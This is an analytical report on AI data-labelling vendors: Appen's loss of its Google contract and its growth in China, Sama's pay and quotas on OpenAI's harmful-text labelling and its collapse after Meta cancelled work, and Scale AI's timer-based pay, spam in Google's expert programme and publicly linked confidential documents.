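Appen's older work explains its dependence on a few companies. A January 2024 CNBC report carried by NBC Philadelphia lists tasks such as judging search results, helping voice assistants understand accents and sorting pictures of products. Few companies need this work in dozens of languages, year after year, unless they run a search engine, voice assistant or online shop across the world. Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon all fit that description, and together they accounted for 80% of Appen's revenue. Appen had about a million freelancers in more than 170 countries to serve them.

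Having five large customers gave Appen limited protection, because they had similar needs and a change in technology could reduce demand from several of them at once. Revenue fell by 13% in 2022 and by 30% in 2023. Capital Brief's *Appen widens first-half loss amid tech slowdown* reports that customers were reconsidering their AI strategies in the first half of 2023, when revenue was already down 24%. Former employees, speaking anonymously to CNBC, blamed years of weak quality control and poor organisation, which they said had left Appen unprepared for generative AI. No published quality scores support or contradict their account.

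Appen had little room to negotiate with Google, as a dispute over wages shows. In 2019 Google told its contractors to pay their workers at least $15 an hour. Appen did not do so, according to letters from some of its workers. After they had organised for months, Appen raised pay for freelancers on Google products in January 2023, but only to between $14 and $14.50. Although Google had set the $15 minimum, it told Bloomberg six months later that its suppliers, as the employers, determined pay.

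Google's business was also less profitable than the rest. Appen's *Customer update and FY23 preliminary results* (2024) gives a gross margin of 26% on Google's work in 2023, counting only payments to the crowd as costs. The whole company's margin was 39.3% in 2024, when Google supplied very little revenue. For a rater paid $14.50 an hour, a 26% margin implies an hourly price of about $19.60, and a 39.3% margin about $23.90. These prices are only illustrative, because raters in other countries earned different wages and Appen may not have billed by the hour. One would expect a low margin when a very large customer bargains with a vendor that depends heavily on its business.

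### Fifty-nine days' notice

On January 20, 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending their contract and that all projects would stop by March 19, 59 days later. Appen had no prior knowledge of the decision. Appen's standard agreement gives customers no right to cancel at will, so its contract with Google must have been easier to leave.

A Google spokesperson, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development*, described the decision as part of a wider review of suppliers, meant to make vendor operations "as efficient as possible". This could refer to price, quality, or the cost of managing many vendors. Google did not publicly criticise Appen's data, and the earlier labour dispute may or may not have played a part. Google later broke with Scale AI as well, in very different circumstances.

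Google had paid Appen $82.8 million of its $273.0 million revenue in 2023, or 30.3%. At a gross margin of 26%, this left Appen with $21.5 million after paying the crowd:

$$82.8 \times 0.26 \approx 21.5$$

The other $61.3 million had gone to the crowd, and Appen could stop spending it when the projects ended. The $21.5 million had helped pay for managers, software and offices, most of which Appen still had. Its underlying operating loss for 2023, before interest, tax, depreciation and a few other items, was $20.4 million. Without the $21.5 million from Google, and with no other changes, the loss would have been roughly $42 million.

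Appen had spent 2023 cutting costs and broke even on a cash basis in November and December, a few weeks before Google gave notice that it was ending the contract. The Alphabet Workers Union said the decision would affect at least 2,000 raters. Google had other vendors for rating work and gave no sign that losing Appen would delay its products.

### Recovery in China

Appen replaced the lost profit faster than one would expect from these numbers. Mathers reports in *Appen trims full-year loss as AI projects boost revenue* that Appen's revenue was $234.3 million in 2024. Excluding the cancelled contract, revenue grew 16%, from $190.2 million in 2023 to $220.9 million. This growth, along with lower costs, turned an underlying operating loss into a profit of $3.5 million.

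Appen's *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) reports that revenue grew by 4.5% to $230.8 million, but this comparison excludes what Google paid in early 2024. Including that money, revenue fell by 1.5%. Gross margin rose to 40.3%, which Appen attributes to a larger share of generative AI projects. Revenue in the China division grew by 75%, largely through work on language models, while revenue in the rest of the company fell by 21%, even excluding Google.

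The gap then widened, according to Appen's accounts for January to June (Appen, 2026). The table compares them with the two previous years. In the latest accounts, the China division includes Japan and Korea. The 2024 figure for the rest of the company includes about $13.4 million from Google.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $234.3m | $230.8m | $119.9m |
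| China division | $58.9m | $102.9m | $76.2m |
| Rest of company | $175.4m | $127.9m | $43.7m |
| China's share | 25% | 45% | 64% |
| Gross margin | 39.3% | 40.3% | 36.7% |

Appen's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 17.5% higher than in the first half of 2025. The China division grew by 80% and made an underlying operating profit of $12.1 million, while the rest of the company shrank by 27% and lost $4.5 million. Gross margin fell from 37.0% to 36.7%. Appen's *H1 FY26 results* (2026) attributes the decline to the company's mix of customers and projects, and notes that margins in China are traditionally lower.

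Appen's revenue outside China can change quickly. Its published margins imply that the business there took in about $41 million in the last quarter of 2025, helped by a generative AI project that grew faster than expected, and about $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. Some of this drop is seasonal, since customers order more in the second half of the year, but first-quarter revenue was also well below the average for early 2025. Revenue rose by 20% in the second quarter. Excluding the largest customer, it rose by 65%, so that customer's spending must have fallen or grown much more slowly than the rest.

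Appen still expects revenue of $270 million to $300 million for 2026, which would return it to about its 2023 level. To reach that range, it needs at least $150 million in the second half, a quarter more than in the first.

### Fewer American customers, but still a few customers

Appen depends somewhat less on its largest customers than it used to, though losing the top five could still ruin it. They supplied 67.9% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 71.4% a year earlier and 80% when all five were American technology giants. Revenue from other customers rose by about 32%, from $29 million to $38 million, while revenue from the top five rose by about 12%.

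The figure for the top five doesn't show how revenue is split among them. If they were equal, each would supply about 14%, and losing one would do less than half the damage that losing Google did, but losing a customer that supplied 40% would do more damage than losing Google.

The larger change is in where Appen's customers are. In the last quarter of 2023, the China business had record revenue of $11.1 million, less than a sixth of Appen's average quarterly revenue that year. It now supplies nearly two-thirds of Appen's revenue and all of its operating profit. Much of its growth comes from Chinese technology companies expanding abroad. Customers in one country are more likely to cut spending together, whether because of a price war, a new regulation or a change in how they train models. Appen has shifted much of its dependence from American companies to Chinese ones, but has reduced its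 overall dependence only a little.

It isn't clear how much of this is work on frontier models. Appen says generative AI drives the growth in China, but also that generative AI, excluding Google, supplied only 29.0% of group revenue in the first half of 2026. That is about $35 million, up roughly $10 million in a year, while the China division grew by $34 million. These statements are hard to reconcile unless Appen defines generative AI narrowly. Appen does not define the category or explain why it still excludes Google more than two years after the contract ended.

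Appen's growth has also tied up cash in work that customers have not yet paid for. At the end of June 2026, Appen had $30.7 million of unbilled work, up from $17.9 million six months earlier, and customers owed another $36.6 million on invoices. The total, $67 million, was more than half of Appen's revenue for the first half of 2026. Cash received from customers in that period fell by 12% from a year earlier, although revenue rose. Appen attributes the unbilled work to differences between its reporting dates and its customers' billing cycles, but a dispute with a large customer could still delay payment for past work, as it could at Innodata.

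Appen's mix of workers is also shifting toward employees. Its spending on freelancers rose 6% over the year, while spending on employees assigned to projects rose 66%, to $21.6 million. Employees may learn a customer's standards better than freelancers who come and go, but they leave Appen more exposed if a customer ends work at short notice, as Innodata already is.

Appen has tried to find other kinds of customers, but in early 2025 its chief executive, Ryan Kolln, said that the divisions selling to ordinary businesses and governments had yet to gain "material traction". Its 2026 strategy concentrates on very large cloud companies and developers of foundation models because they have the most money to spend on data, though they are also the customers best able to drop Appen, as Google did.

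## Sama: an hourly price and daily quotas

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of labelling harmful text, and Sama paid its raters in Kenya less than $2 an hour after tax. The work ran from November 2021 to March 2022. Most of the evidence comes from Perrigo's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME magazine. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who stayed anonymous to protect their jobs. Both companies replied with statements that dispute parts of the employees' account, and neither has published the contracts.

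### Labels for a filter

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had learned from hundreds of billions of words of internet text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that much text by hand. OpenAI instead trained a second model on examples that people had labelled, so that it could detect harmful passages. OpenAI built this detector into ChatGPT and said the work also helped it remove harmful material from training data.

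In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama assigned about three dozen people to the work, with one team for each subject. Some passages described child abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail, and four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred.

Because the work ended early, OpenAI did not pay the full $200,000. It valued the contracts at about $150,000, enough for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour.

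### The billed hour and the paid hour

Most of the raters were "agents", the most junior grade. Their basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170. They got about $70 more a month because the material was explicit, plus commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Agents earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could take home up to $2 an hour.

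For each hour billed, OpenAI therefore paid $10.50 to $11.18 more than a rater took home. Raters took home 11% to 16% of what OpenAI paid. Sama gave a higher range for pay, $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but declined to say which jobs paid the most. At the top of that range, the difference is $8.76.

Sama replied that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and team leaders and quality analysts who worked only on this project. This is a fair objection to treating the whole gap between that price and workers' take-home pay as profit. Take-home pay also excludes taxes, which were part of the wages Sama paid. Sama also ran an office with salaried staff, while vendors such as Appen rely mostly on freelancers who work from home.

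Supervision probably explains only a small part of the gap, though. Suppose an agent costs Sama $2 an hour including taxes and benefits, and every ten agents need two quality analysts at $3 an hour and a team leader at $5. The payroll for each billed hour would then be

$$\frac{10 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 + 5}{10} = 3.10$$

dollars, which leaves $9.40 for offices, computers, counsellors, recruitment, sales, American managers and profit. I made up these wages, but analysts and team leaders would have to be very numerous or very well paid to change the picture much.

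The $9.40 an hour may still not have made Sama much money. Over 12,000 hours it comes to about $113,000, and employing a couple of managers in San Francisco for a year could cost that much. Sama doesn't publish accounts for individual projects, so its profit on this one is unknown.

OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for paying its employees. This is normal for an hourly contract, but it means that the customer can pay more without the workers receiving any of it. An extra dollar an hour, passed on in full and untaxed, would have raised OpenAI's bill by 8% and the lowest-paid agents' take-home pay by 76%. To be sure of that result, OpenAI would have had to write a minimum wage into the contract and check payslips.

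### Seventy passages or 250

Three employees said Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. The table applies OpenAI's hourly price to each figure, ignoring breaks.

| Passages per shift | Time for each | OpenAI's cost for each | Labels from 12,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7.7 minutes | $1.61 | 93,000 |
| 150 (employees' lower figure) | 3.6 minutes | $0.75 | 200,000 |
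| 250 (employees' higher figure) | 2.2 minutes | $0.45 | 333,000 |

According to Perrigo, OpenAI sent Sama "tens of thousands" of passages. That total fits Sama's figure of 70 best if one rater labelled each passage, but it also fits the employees' figures if several raters labelled the same passage so that Sama could measure how often they agreed. Alternatively, 70 may have been the official number and managers may have pushed for more, or the targets may have varied with passage length. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

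OpenAI said it set no productivity targets, and a vendor that bills by the hour earns more when its raters are slow, so the quotas are puzzling. But a contract can create a quota without mentioning one if it caps the hours the client will pay for. If, for example, OpenAI wants 90,000 passages and will pay for at most 12,000 hours, raters have to average 67.5 passages a shift. At 50 a shift, the job takes 16,200 hours, and Sama must either persuade OpenAI to pay for the extra 4,200 or supply them for free. Although the invoice lists hours, OpenAI is in effect buying passages at $1.67 each, and Sama bears the cost of slow work.

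Nobody outside the two companies knows whether these contracts had such a ceiling, but the agreed total of $200,000 makes one plausible. Even without a ceiling, Sama had a reason to hurry, because it was hoping for more work from OpenAI and a customer comparing vendors will notice the cost per passage.

### Long passages and distressing ones

The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At a reading speed of 250 words a minute, a 1,000-word passage takes four minutes, nearly twice the average time available at 250 passages a shift. A rater who reads it properly has to save time on other passages, most obviously by skimming them, which works badly when the important part comes late.

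In March 2022, a rater asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story she was labelling counted as sexual violence, since it began with a rape but the victim later seemed to take part willingly. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. A rater in a hurry might have read only the first few paragraphs, chosen "sexual violence" and missed the ambiguity.

Accuracy targets should discourage careless labeling because Sama's analysts could catch it, but an analyst who also skims the passage will probably agree with the rater. There is no public account of how OpenAI checked the labels or what error rate it accepted, so it isn't clear whether the quotas made the detector worse.

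A rater who needs a break after reading a distressing passage falls behind. All four employees said counselling sessions were unhelpful, and were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said Sama offered them only group sessions. Sama called that incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups.

Perrigo doesn't report whether the contract let Sama bill for the hours workers spent with a counsellor. If it didn't, each of those hours cost Sama $12.50 in lost revenue on top of the counsellor's fee.

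OpenAI said it had understood that raters could refuse any work without a penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. But refusing the work by leaving the project altogether would cost a rater the $70 bonus, which added about 41% to an agent's basic salary. Raters whom Sama later moved to other work lost this bonus. The commission for hitting every target was much smaller, at most 12 cents an hour, or about $1 a shift.

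### Cancelled eight months early

In February 2022 Sama began a pilot for another OpenAI project, which involved collecting sexual and violent images. It delivered 1,400 images, and OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. Sama probably billed the pilot by the hour as well, since the total equals exactly 63 hours at $12.50, or seven nine-hour shifts.

A billing document lists some of the images under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content, and that OpenAI asked for "some illegal categories" in additional instructions after work began. Sama's staff in East Africa objected, and the company stopped the pilot and gave notice on all its work for OpenAI. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse and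 had not opened these ones.

Appen's standard agreement requires both sides to approve changes in writing. A similar rule might have ensured that someone with the authority to refuse the new categories saw them.

Managers gave the raters another reason for the cancellation, an investigation of Sama's work for Facebook that TIME had published on February 14. Sama's moderators had watched videos of executions and child abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days after the investigation appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that Sama would be "winding down the OpenAI work". A Lufthansa subsidiary asked to be removed from Sama's website and later ended its business with the company.

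Both reasons could be true. Illegal images would have been enough to end the pilot, and the bad publicity helps explain why Sama also dropped the text contracts. The size of the contracts may have mattered too. Sama gave up OpenAI's $200,000 within weeks but kept moderating for Facebook, under a $3.9 million contract, until March 2023. Sama said it had spent the final year moving clients' work elsewhere.

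The raters had no say in the decision. One recalled that when Sama told them it no longer wanted to expose them to such material, "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Sama moved most of them to lower-paid work, and others lost their jobs. For an agent on basic pay, losing the $70 bonus meant a cut of about 29%. Sama lost perhaps $50,000 in revenue. OpenAI did not receive the remaining labels but still released ChatGPT that November.

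### What the social mission changed

As a non-profit, Sama aimed to reduce poverty by giving people digital work. It later became a B-corp, a business certified as meeting social and environmental standards, and marketed its work as "ethical AI". It says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

*IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the economists David Atkin and Antoinette Schoar with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37% more a month than the comparison group, while those who received only the training had gained nothing after two and a half years.

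So the benefit seems to have come from the job, which Sama could offer only while a customer was paying for the work. Raters who had left Sama also reported higher earnings, but they may have been the more employable ones to begin with.

Kenya has more than one minimum wage, so whether Sama's pay looks high or low depends on which one it is compared with. The trial puts pay at Sama's Nairobi centre at about $301 a month, roughly 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. But Perrigo notes that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than Sama's agents on the OpenAI project took home.

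Sama's social mission gave it less power over its customers. Clients told researchers that its social impact was "the cherry on top", which suggests they wouldn't pay much extra for it. Samasource said in 2017 that donors had heavily subsidised the organisation for eight years. The mission also didn't make it safe for raters to complain. In 2019 Daniel Motaung tried to organise a union among Sama's Facebook moderators, and Sama dismissed him. According to his dismissal letter, he had put Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

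### Meta's smart glasses

Facebook's owner, Meta, had been a customer since 2017, when it hired Sama to label data with about 1,500 staff. After leaving content moderation and language work in 2023, Sama said it would concentrate on labelling images and video. This was supposed to end its work with sensitive content, but its raters soon saw such content again in footage from Meta's smart glasses.

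In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers published an investigation based on interviews with Sama's raters. The Decoder reports that the raters labelled and described images and videos from the glasses to train Meta's AI, and that some clips showed people undressing or having sex. Raters also read transcripts to check whether the AI had answered users' questions properly. Meta said it used human reviewers to improve the product and had users' clear consent. Data regulators in Britain and Kenya took up the matter.

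Meta paused the work and then ended it. On April 16, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees in Nairobi. TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi* quotes Sama saying that "a significant number" of them were on the Meta project, so some may have been support staff or on other teams. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports that the workers got six days' notice.

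Meta and Sama disagree about why Meta ended the work. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Meta said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that it had consistently met Meta's standards for operations, security and quality, and that Meta had never notified it of a failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement thought Meta meant "standards of secrecy" and was punishing Sama because its workers had spoken out. Meta did not respond to that allegation.

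Meta has not said which standard Sama missed. If it was confidentiality, Sama could have delivered accurate labels on time and still lost the contract. Meta would have had a legitimate concern, since raters had described users' private footage to journalists. But without those interviews, users would have learned less about who was watching their footage. A vendor that loses a contract this way has good reason to monitor raters more closely and discourage them from talking, even about problems the customer needs to know about.

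The table compares the three contracts that Sama lost or gave up.

| Work | Ended | Who ended it | Reported value | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text labelling for OpenAI | March 2022 | Sama | $200,000 agreed | About 36 moved to other work or lost their jobs |
| Moderation for Facebook | March 2023 | Sama | $3.9 million | About 200 jobs lost |
| Data labelling for Meta | April 2026 | Meta | Not public | 1,108 redundancies, including some on other work |

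Sama could end its work for OpenAI because it had other work for most of the raters. It tried to keep its Meta contract but failed, and WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* says that no other client was waiting to take on the staff. Sama's accounts are private, so Meta's share of its revenue is unknown, but the redundancies show that much of the Nairobi office depended on Meta.

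In November 2026, TIME (2026) reported that Sama was liquidating. The company had been in court since 2022, when former Facebook moderators sued it and Meta over pay and mental-health support. Losing the Meta contract probably made those cases harder to afford.

A week later the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan campaign group, called for compensation for affected workers and tighter rules for outsourcing. The group argues that the present system leaves workers to seek redress from a contractor while its customer benefits from their work (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). With Sama in liquidation, the moderators may recover little from it even if they win, so much now depends on whether the courts hold Meta responsible for people it never formally employed.

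## Scale AI: paying many raters by the task and controlling quality

Scale AI used freelancers who worked from home and earned money only when they had a task, whereas Sama put salaried raters in an office. Scale's revenue grew from nearly $300 million in 2022 (The Tynan Files, a newsletter) to $870 million in 2024 (*Scale AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, which copies Wikipedia). Fortune (2025) names Google, Meta and OpenAI as prominent customers at the time of Meta's investment in June 2025. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* also lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Cohere. Scale is private and does not publish each customer's share of its revenue.

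Scale's contracts with the labs are secret, so the evidence about its methods comes from leaked documents, lawsuits, mostly anonymous contractors and Scale's own statements. The market-research firm Sacra reports in *Per-Unit Pricing Fuels Scale Growth* that customers pay Scale per unit of data, and estimates Scale's gross margin at above 50%. Sacra compares this with 24% at Appen, but Appen's own accounts show 39.3% for 2024, so Sacra's figures for the two companies may not be comparable. If Sacra is right about Scale, raters received less than $435 million of its 2024 revenue. That roughly fits a statement by Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, that Outlier's contributors had earned "hundreds of millions of dollars" in a year.

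If Scale did sell by the unit, slow work would have cut its profit, but its pay rules moved much of that risk to the raters.

### A crowd on demand

Scale recruited workers through two subsidiaries. Remotasks mainly labelled images, though it also supplied people for chatbot projects. Outlier, founded in 2023, concentrates on text for language models. In 2024, one Remotasks Slack channel had 461,000 members and an Outlier channel had 107,000, according to Inc.'s *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024). Many of these members were probably inactive. Outlier now has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026).

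Recruiting on this scale depends on automatic sign-up. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a process in which the applicant enters a name, address and phone number, uploads identity and tax documents, and sets up payment. The platform then marks the account "ready to task". Remotasks also used qualification exams and training, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*.

Scale divided a lab's order into small tasks and gave each project a code name, such as Cabbage Patch or Jellyfish Rubrics. An allocations team assigned raters to the projects. On some projects, software flagged faults while the rater was still working. Raters also received feedback from their peers, and queue managers reviewed and approved submissions. The customer could then reject what Scale delivered. No public document describes all these checks for a single project, so some work may have passed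 through only one or two of them.

This system suited labs with large, irregular orders. Scale could start a project with people who had already signed up, and Outlier's terms did not guarantee them work after it ended. Unlike Innodata's employees, Outlier's raters earned nothing while they waited for the next project. One rater in Portugal described emails at one in the morning announcing tasks that were gone by breakfast. Having more raters than tasks helps a vendor meet sudden demand, but many of those raters get little practice on any one project.

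### What the timer paid for

AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 workers at Outlier and its competitors. Outlier's raters described a timer that started when they opened a task. If the time ran out, they could give up and stop being paid, or continue at a lower rate. On some projects, a rater who still hadn't finished after a further period received nothing for the whole task. Outlier says on its website that lower rates apply during onboarding and "project overtime phases".

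Former workers have made similar allegations in lawsuits. Steve McKinney, a former rater, sued in December 2024. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he said Scale advertised $25 to $40 an hour, then cut or refused pay when projects went over its time limits. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that another former worker, Chloe Agape, alleged in May 2025 that Scale stopped paying once the time allotted for a task ran out. Scale called such claims inaccurate and said its teams worked to ensure fair pay.

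Suppose a project pays $30 an hour for the first 60 minutes of a task and $15 an hour for the next 30, but nothing if the rater doesn't finish within those 90 minutes. These rates are invented, but the rules follow the raters' descriptions.

| Time taken | Pay for the task | Pay per hour worked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $10.00 | $30 |
| 60 minutes | $30.00 | $30 |
| 90 minutes | $37.50 | $25 |
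| Unfinished after 90 minutes | $0 | $0 |

After an hour, a rater who has a complete answer but doubts it can earn $7.50 by checking it for another half-hour, or submit it and earn $15 in the same time on a new task. After 85 minutes, the rater has a strong reason to submit anything the software will accept. A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two faults. The teacher fixed one, couldn't find the other, and faced losing all pay for the task as time ran out. A rater in that position may well keep changing the text until the warning disappears, whether or not the answer improves.

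The timer also rewards slowness on easy tasks. A rater who finishes in 20 minutes earns $20 more by leaving the task open for the full hour. Scale therefore had good reason to set a limit, since it would otherwise pay for time when nobody was working. But it is hard to set one limit for tasks that vary a lot in length. If the limit is too short, careful raters lose money or leave, while raters who cut corners can still earn the full rate.

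Unpaid preparation is probably worse for the data. Outlier's raters said training and meetings were mostly unpaid. John, a rater in Britain on $15 an hour, spent about 36 hours on paid work and 12 on training, so he effectively earned $11.25 an hour. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. Amber Rogowicz, who sued Scale in January 2025, alleged that she worked about ten hours on a typical day and was paid for five, partly because reading instructions didn't count, according to a news report reposted on steamdeveloper.pages.dev.

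The instructions define what the lab considers a good answer. If raters aren't paid for the hour it takes to read them and the project may end the next day, it makes sense for them to skim the instructions and learn from rejected tasks instead. The size of this effect is unknown because no one has published error rates for Scale's raters with paid and unpaid training.

In his complaint, McKinney alleges that the time limits left raters too little time to draft material on subjects such as self-harm and violence, which developers could use to build safeguards (Bloomberg Law, *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says*, 2024). A hurried rater might write a refusal that sounds responsible but doesn't help someone in danger. It isn't clear whether Scale chose these limits or calculated them from what the customer would pay.

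Remotasks often paid by the task instead of the hour. Pay on some of its projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted by The Tynan Files. Outsource Accelerator reports that workers in the Philippines also complained of late, reduced or missing payments, while Scale said delays were "exceedingly rare". Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* reports that nearly 75% of the more than 5,000 workers the company surveyed rated their experience four or five out of five. A survey of workers on the platform could easily miss those who had left or lost their accounts.

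Scale closed many Kenyan accounts in March 2024, and workers said it owed them money. Scale told AFP that the account holders had broken its rules and that it had paid for all completed tasks. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as completed, since a rater can finish a task that Scale later rejects.

### Thirty-seven rejected spreadsheets

The best-documented dispute over rejected data involves Bulba Ice, a Remotasks project that bought data from small businesses. It offered up to $700 for each dataset that met its criteria, but only if the customer accepted the data. Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, submitted five datasets containing sales totals, types of appointment and examples of stock. Remotasks accepted three and paid her $2,100.

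Alderson then produced 37 more in one weekend in January 2024, which would have earned her $25,900 at $700 each. About three months later, Remotasks told her it had rejected all of them because they repeated certain questions. She told Inc. that a Remotasks manager had said repeating questions was allowed.

Much of the problem came from the pricing. A lab learns a lot from the first spreadsheet from a hair salon and probably very little from the fortieth, but Remotasks offered up to $700 for either. It would have done better to limit the number of datasets from each business or pay less for later ones. Rejecting repetitive data may have been reasonable, but the contributor needed to know the rule before spending a weekend on the work.

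On Bulba Ice, Scale also passed the risk of rejection to contributors, who couldn't see how the customer made its decision. Appen's standard agreement gives customers five business days to object to a delivery, but Bulba Ice contributors waited months. One manager had to answer questions from more than a thousand people. The manager told Inc. that when the project stopped in March, Scale said not to answer contributors' messages.

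Scale said that reviews had taken longer because more people responded than it expected, and that it had paid in full for every eligible dataset. Inc.'s reporting gives some support to the claim that Scale was overwhelmed. But contributors disputed that Scale had told each of them what happened to their submissions. William Webster received $5,600 four months late, after saying he would call a lawyer. Scale had little financial reason to hire more reviewers, because slow reviews delayed its payments to contributors.

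A later rule against duplicates created a different problem. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reported that Scale's raters had combed through Instagram accounts and copied copyrighted work for training material. Some tasks required data that no other rater had uploaded, so raters kept searching after the obvious sources ran out. The rule helps a lab avoid paying twice for the same photograph, but unless the vendor checks where each item came from, it also rewards raters for finding material that the people in it never expected anyone to collect.

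### Spam in Google's expert programme

In June 2025, Inc. reported on leaked documents from Bulba Experts, another Scale programme. "Bulba" was Scale's code name for Google's Bard, and Google wanted answers from experts in particular fields. According to Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, between March 2023 and April 2024 Scale received large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

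Gibberish is easier to spot than a chatbot's explanation of a physics problem, which may be fluent and well organised but contain an error that only a physicist would notice. Such explanations were also bad value for Google, which was paying for human expertise because chatbots still made these errors. If the text came from ChatGPT, Google risked training Bard to copy a competitor's mistakes.

Former contractors told Inc., Landymore's source, that spam got in because Scale didn't check whether applicants had the degrees customers asked for. Another former contributor, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), said there was "no authentication at the beginning". A former queue manager who reviewed submissions said that the allocations team once sent 800 spammers to the manager's team, where they spammed every task. There were too few reviewers to catch them all, and many got paid. Some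 whom Scale did catch came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Payment gave people a reason to exploit these gaps. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's answer spends a minute on work that might take an expert an hour. The rater can then start another task if paid a flat price per task, or leave the timer running if paid by time. Either way, the rater profits if the money arrives before anyone detects the fraud. Bulba Ice had the opposite problem, since its contributors waited months for a decision on finished work.

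Scale also paid more to people who claimed the right background. Outlier says that PhDs may earn higher rates, and an undated Scale AI job advertisement offered PhD holders $50 an hour. Pay across the labelling industry also varied by country, from $1 an hour in Kenya to $25 or more in the United States, according to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in verified European accounts, which workers in poorer countries could use to get better-paid tasks. Workers could therefore earn more by using a false identity, which weak screening made easy.

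Scale's countermeasures against spammers were rather crude. In memos, Scale told staff to refuse or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. The bans would have excluded honest raters along with spammers, and a spammer could get around them with a VPN or someone else's account.

Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. An example with invented error rates shows why such a tool can't replace reviewers. If 200 of 1,000 answers were machine-written, and the tool caught 80% of those but wrongly flagged 10% of the human-written ones, it would flag 160 machine-written answers and 80 human-written ones, and miss 40 machine-written ones. A third of the flagged answers would be human-written, so Scale would need a person to check each one before withholding pay.

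A Scale spokesperson said that Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. This reply doesn't necessarily conflict with the documents, since Scale could have received a lot of spam, paid for some of it and still removed nearly all of it before Google saw the data. But the former queue manager's account makes it hard to believe that Scale caught nearly all of it. No one has published the share of spam in the delivered data, or said what Google checked before it accepted the work.

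Weak screening and rapid growth probably explain more of this episode than payment by the task does. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, when the leaked records begin, and needed training data quickly. Paying experts by the hour would not have stopped impostors from using ChatGPT. Checking degrees would have excluded many of them, but it would have slowed recruitment, and some real experts might still have pasted in ChatGPT's answers. A lab can easily count the answers it receives each day but can't tell from them whether the author has a physics degree. Unless the lab asks for proof, a vendor under pressure to deliver can go a long time without checking credentials.

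### Confidential projects behind public links

Also in June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept instructions for customers' projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Its journalists viewed thousands of pages in 85 documents about work for Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Several were labeled "confidential". One set showed how Google had used ChatGPT to improve Bard, and another contained hundreds of conversation prompts for an xAI project.

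The files also included spreadsheets that listed raters' names and private email addresses, and some spreadsheets identified people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Business Insider did not find that anyone had used the open files to attack Scale or its customers. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it managed.

Public links save a vendor time when it shares project instructions. If 1,000 freelancers join a project at once, each needs the instructions before starting work. To restrict the documents, the vendor has to match every rater to an account, grant access, help people who can't log in and remove access when they leave. At five minutes a person, this would take 83 hours of staff time. A public link takes a few seconds, but a rater whom Scale dismisses for cheating can still use it to read the lab's plans.

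Scale could have reduced this conflict with modest effort. Google Docs lets an administrator give a whole group access at once, provided the organisation knows who belongs in the group. The weak identity checks that let spammers into Bulba Experts would have made this less effective, because an approved reader could be using a borrowed account. But a restricted link would still have kept out anyone without access to an approved account. Scale was able to disable public sharing after the report, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

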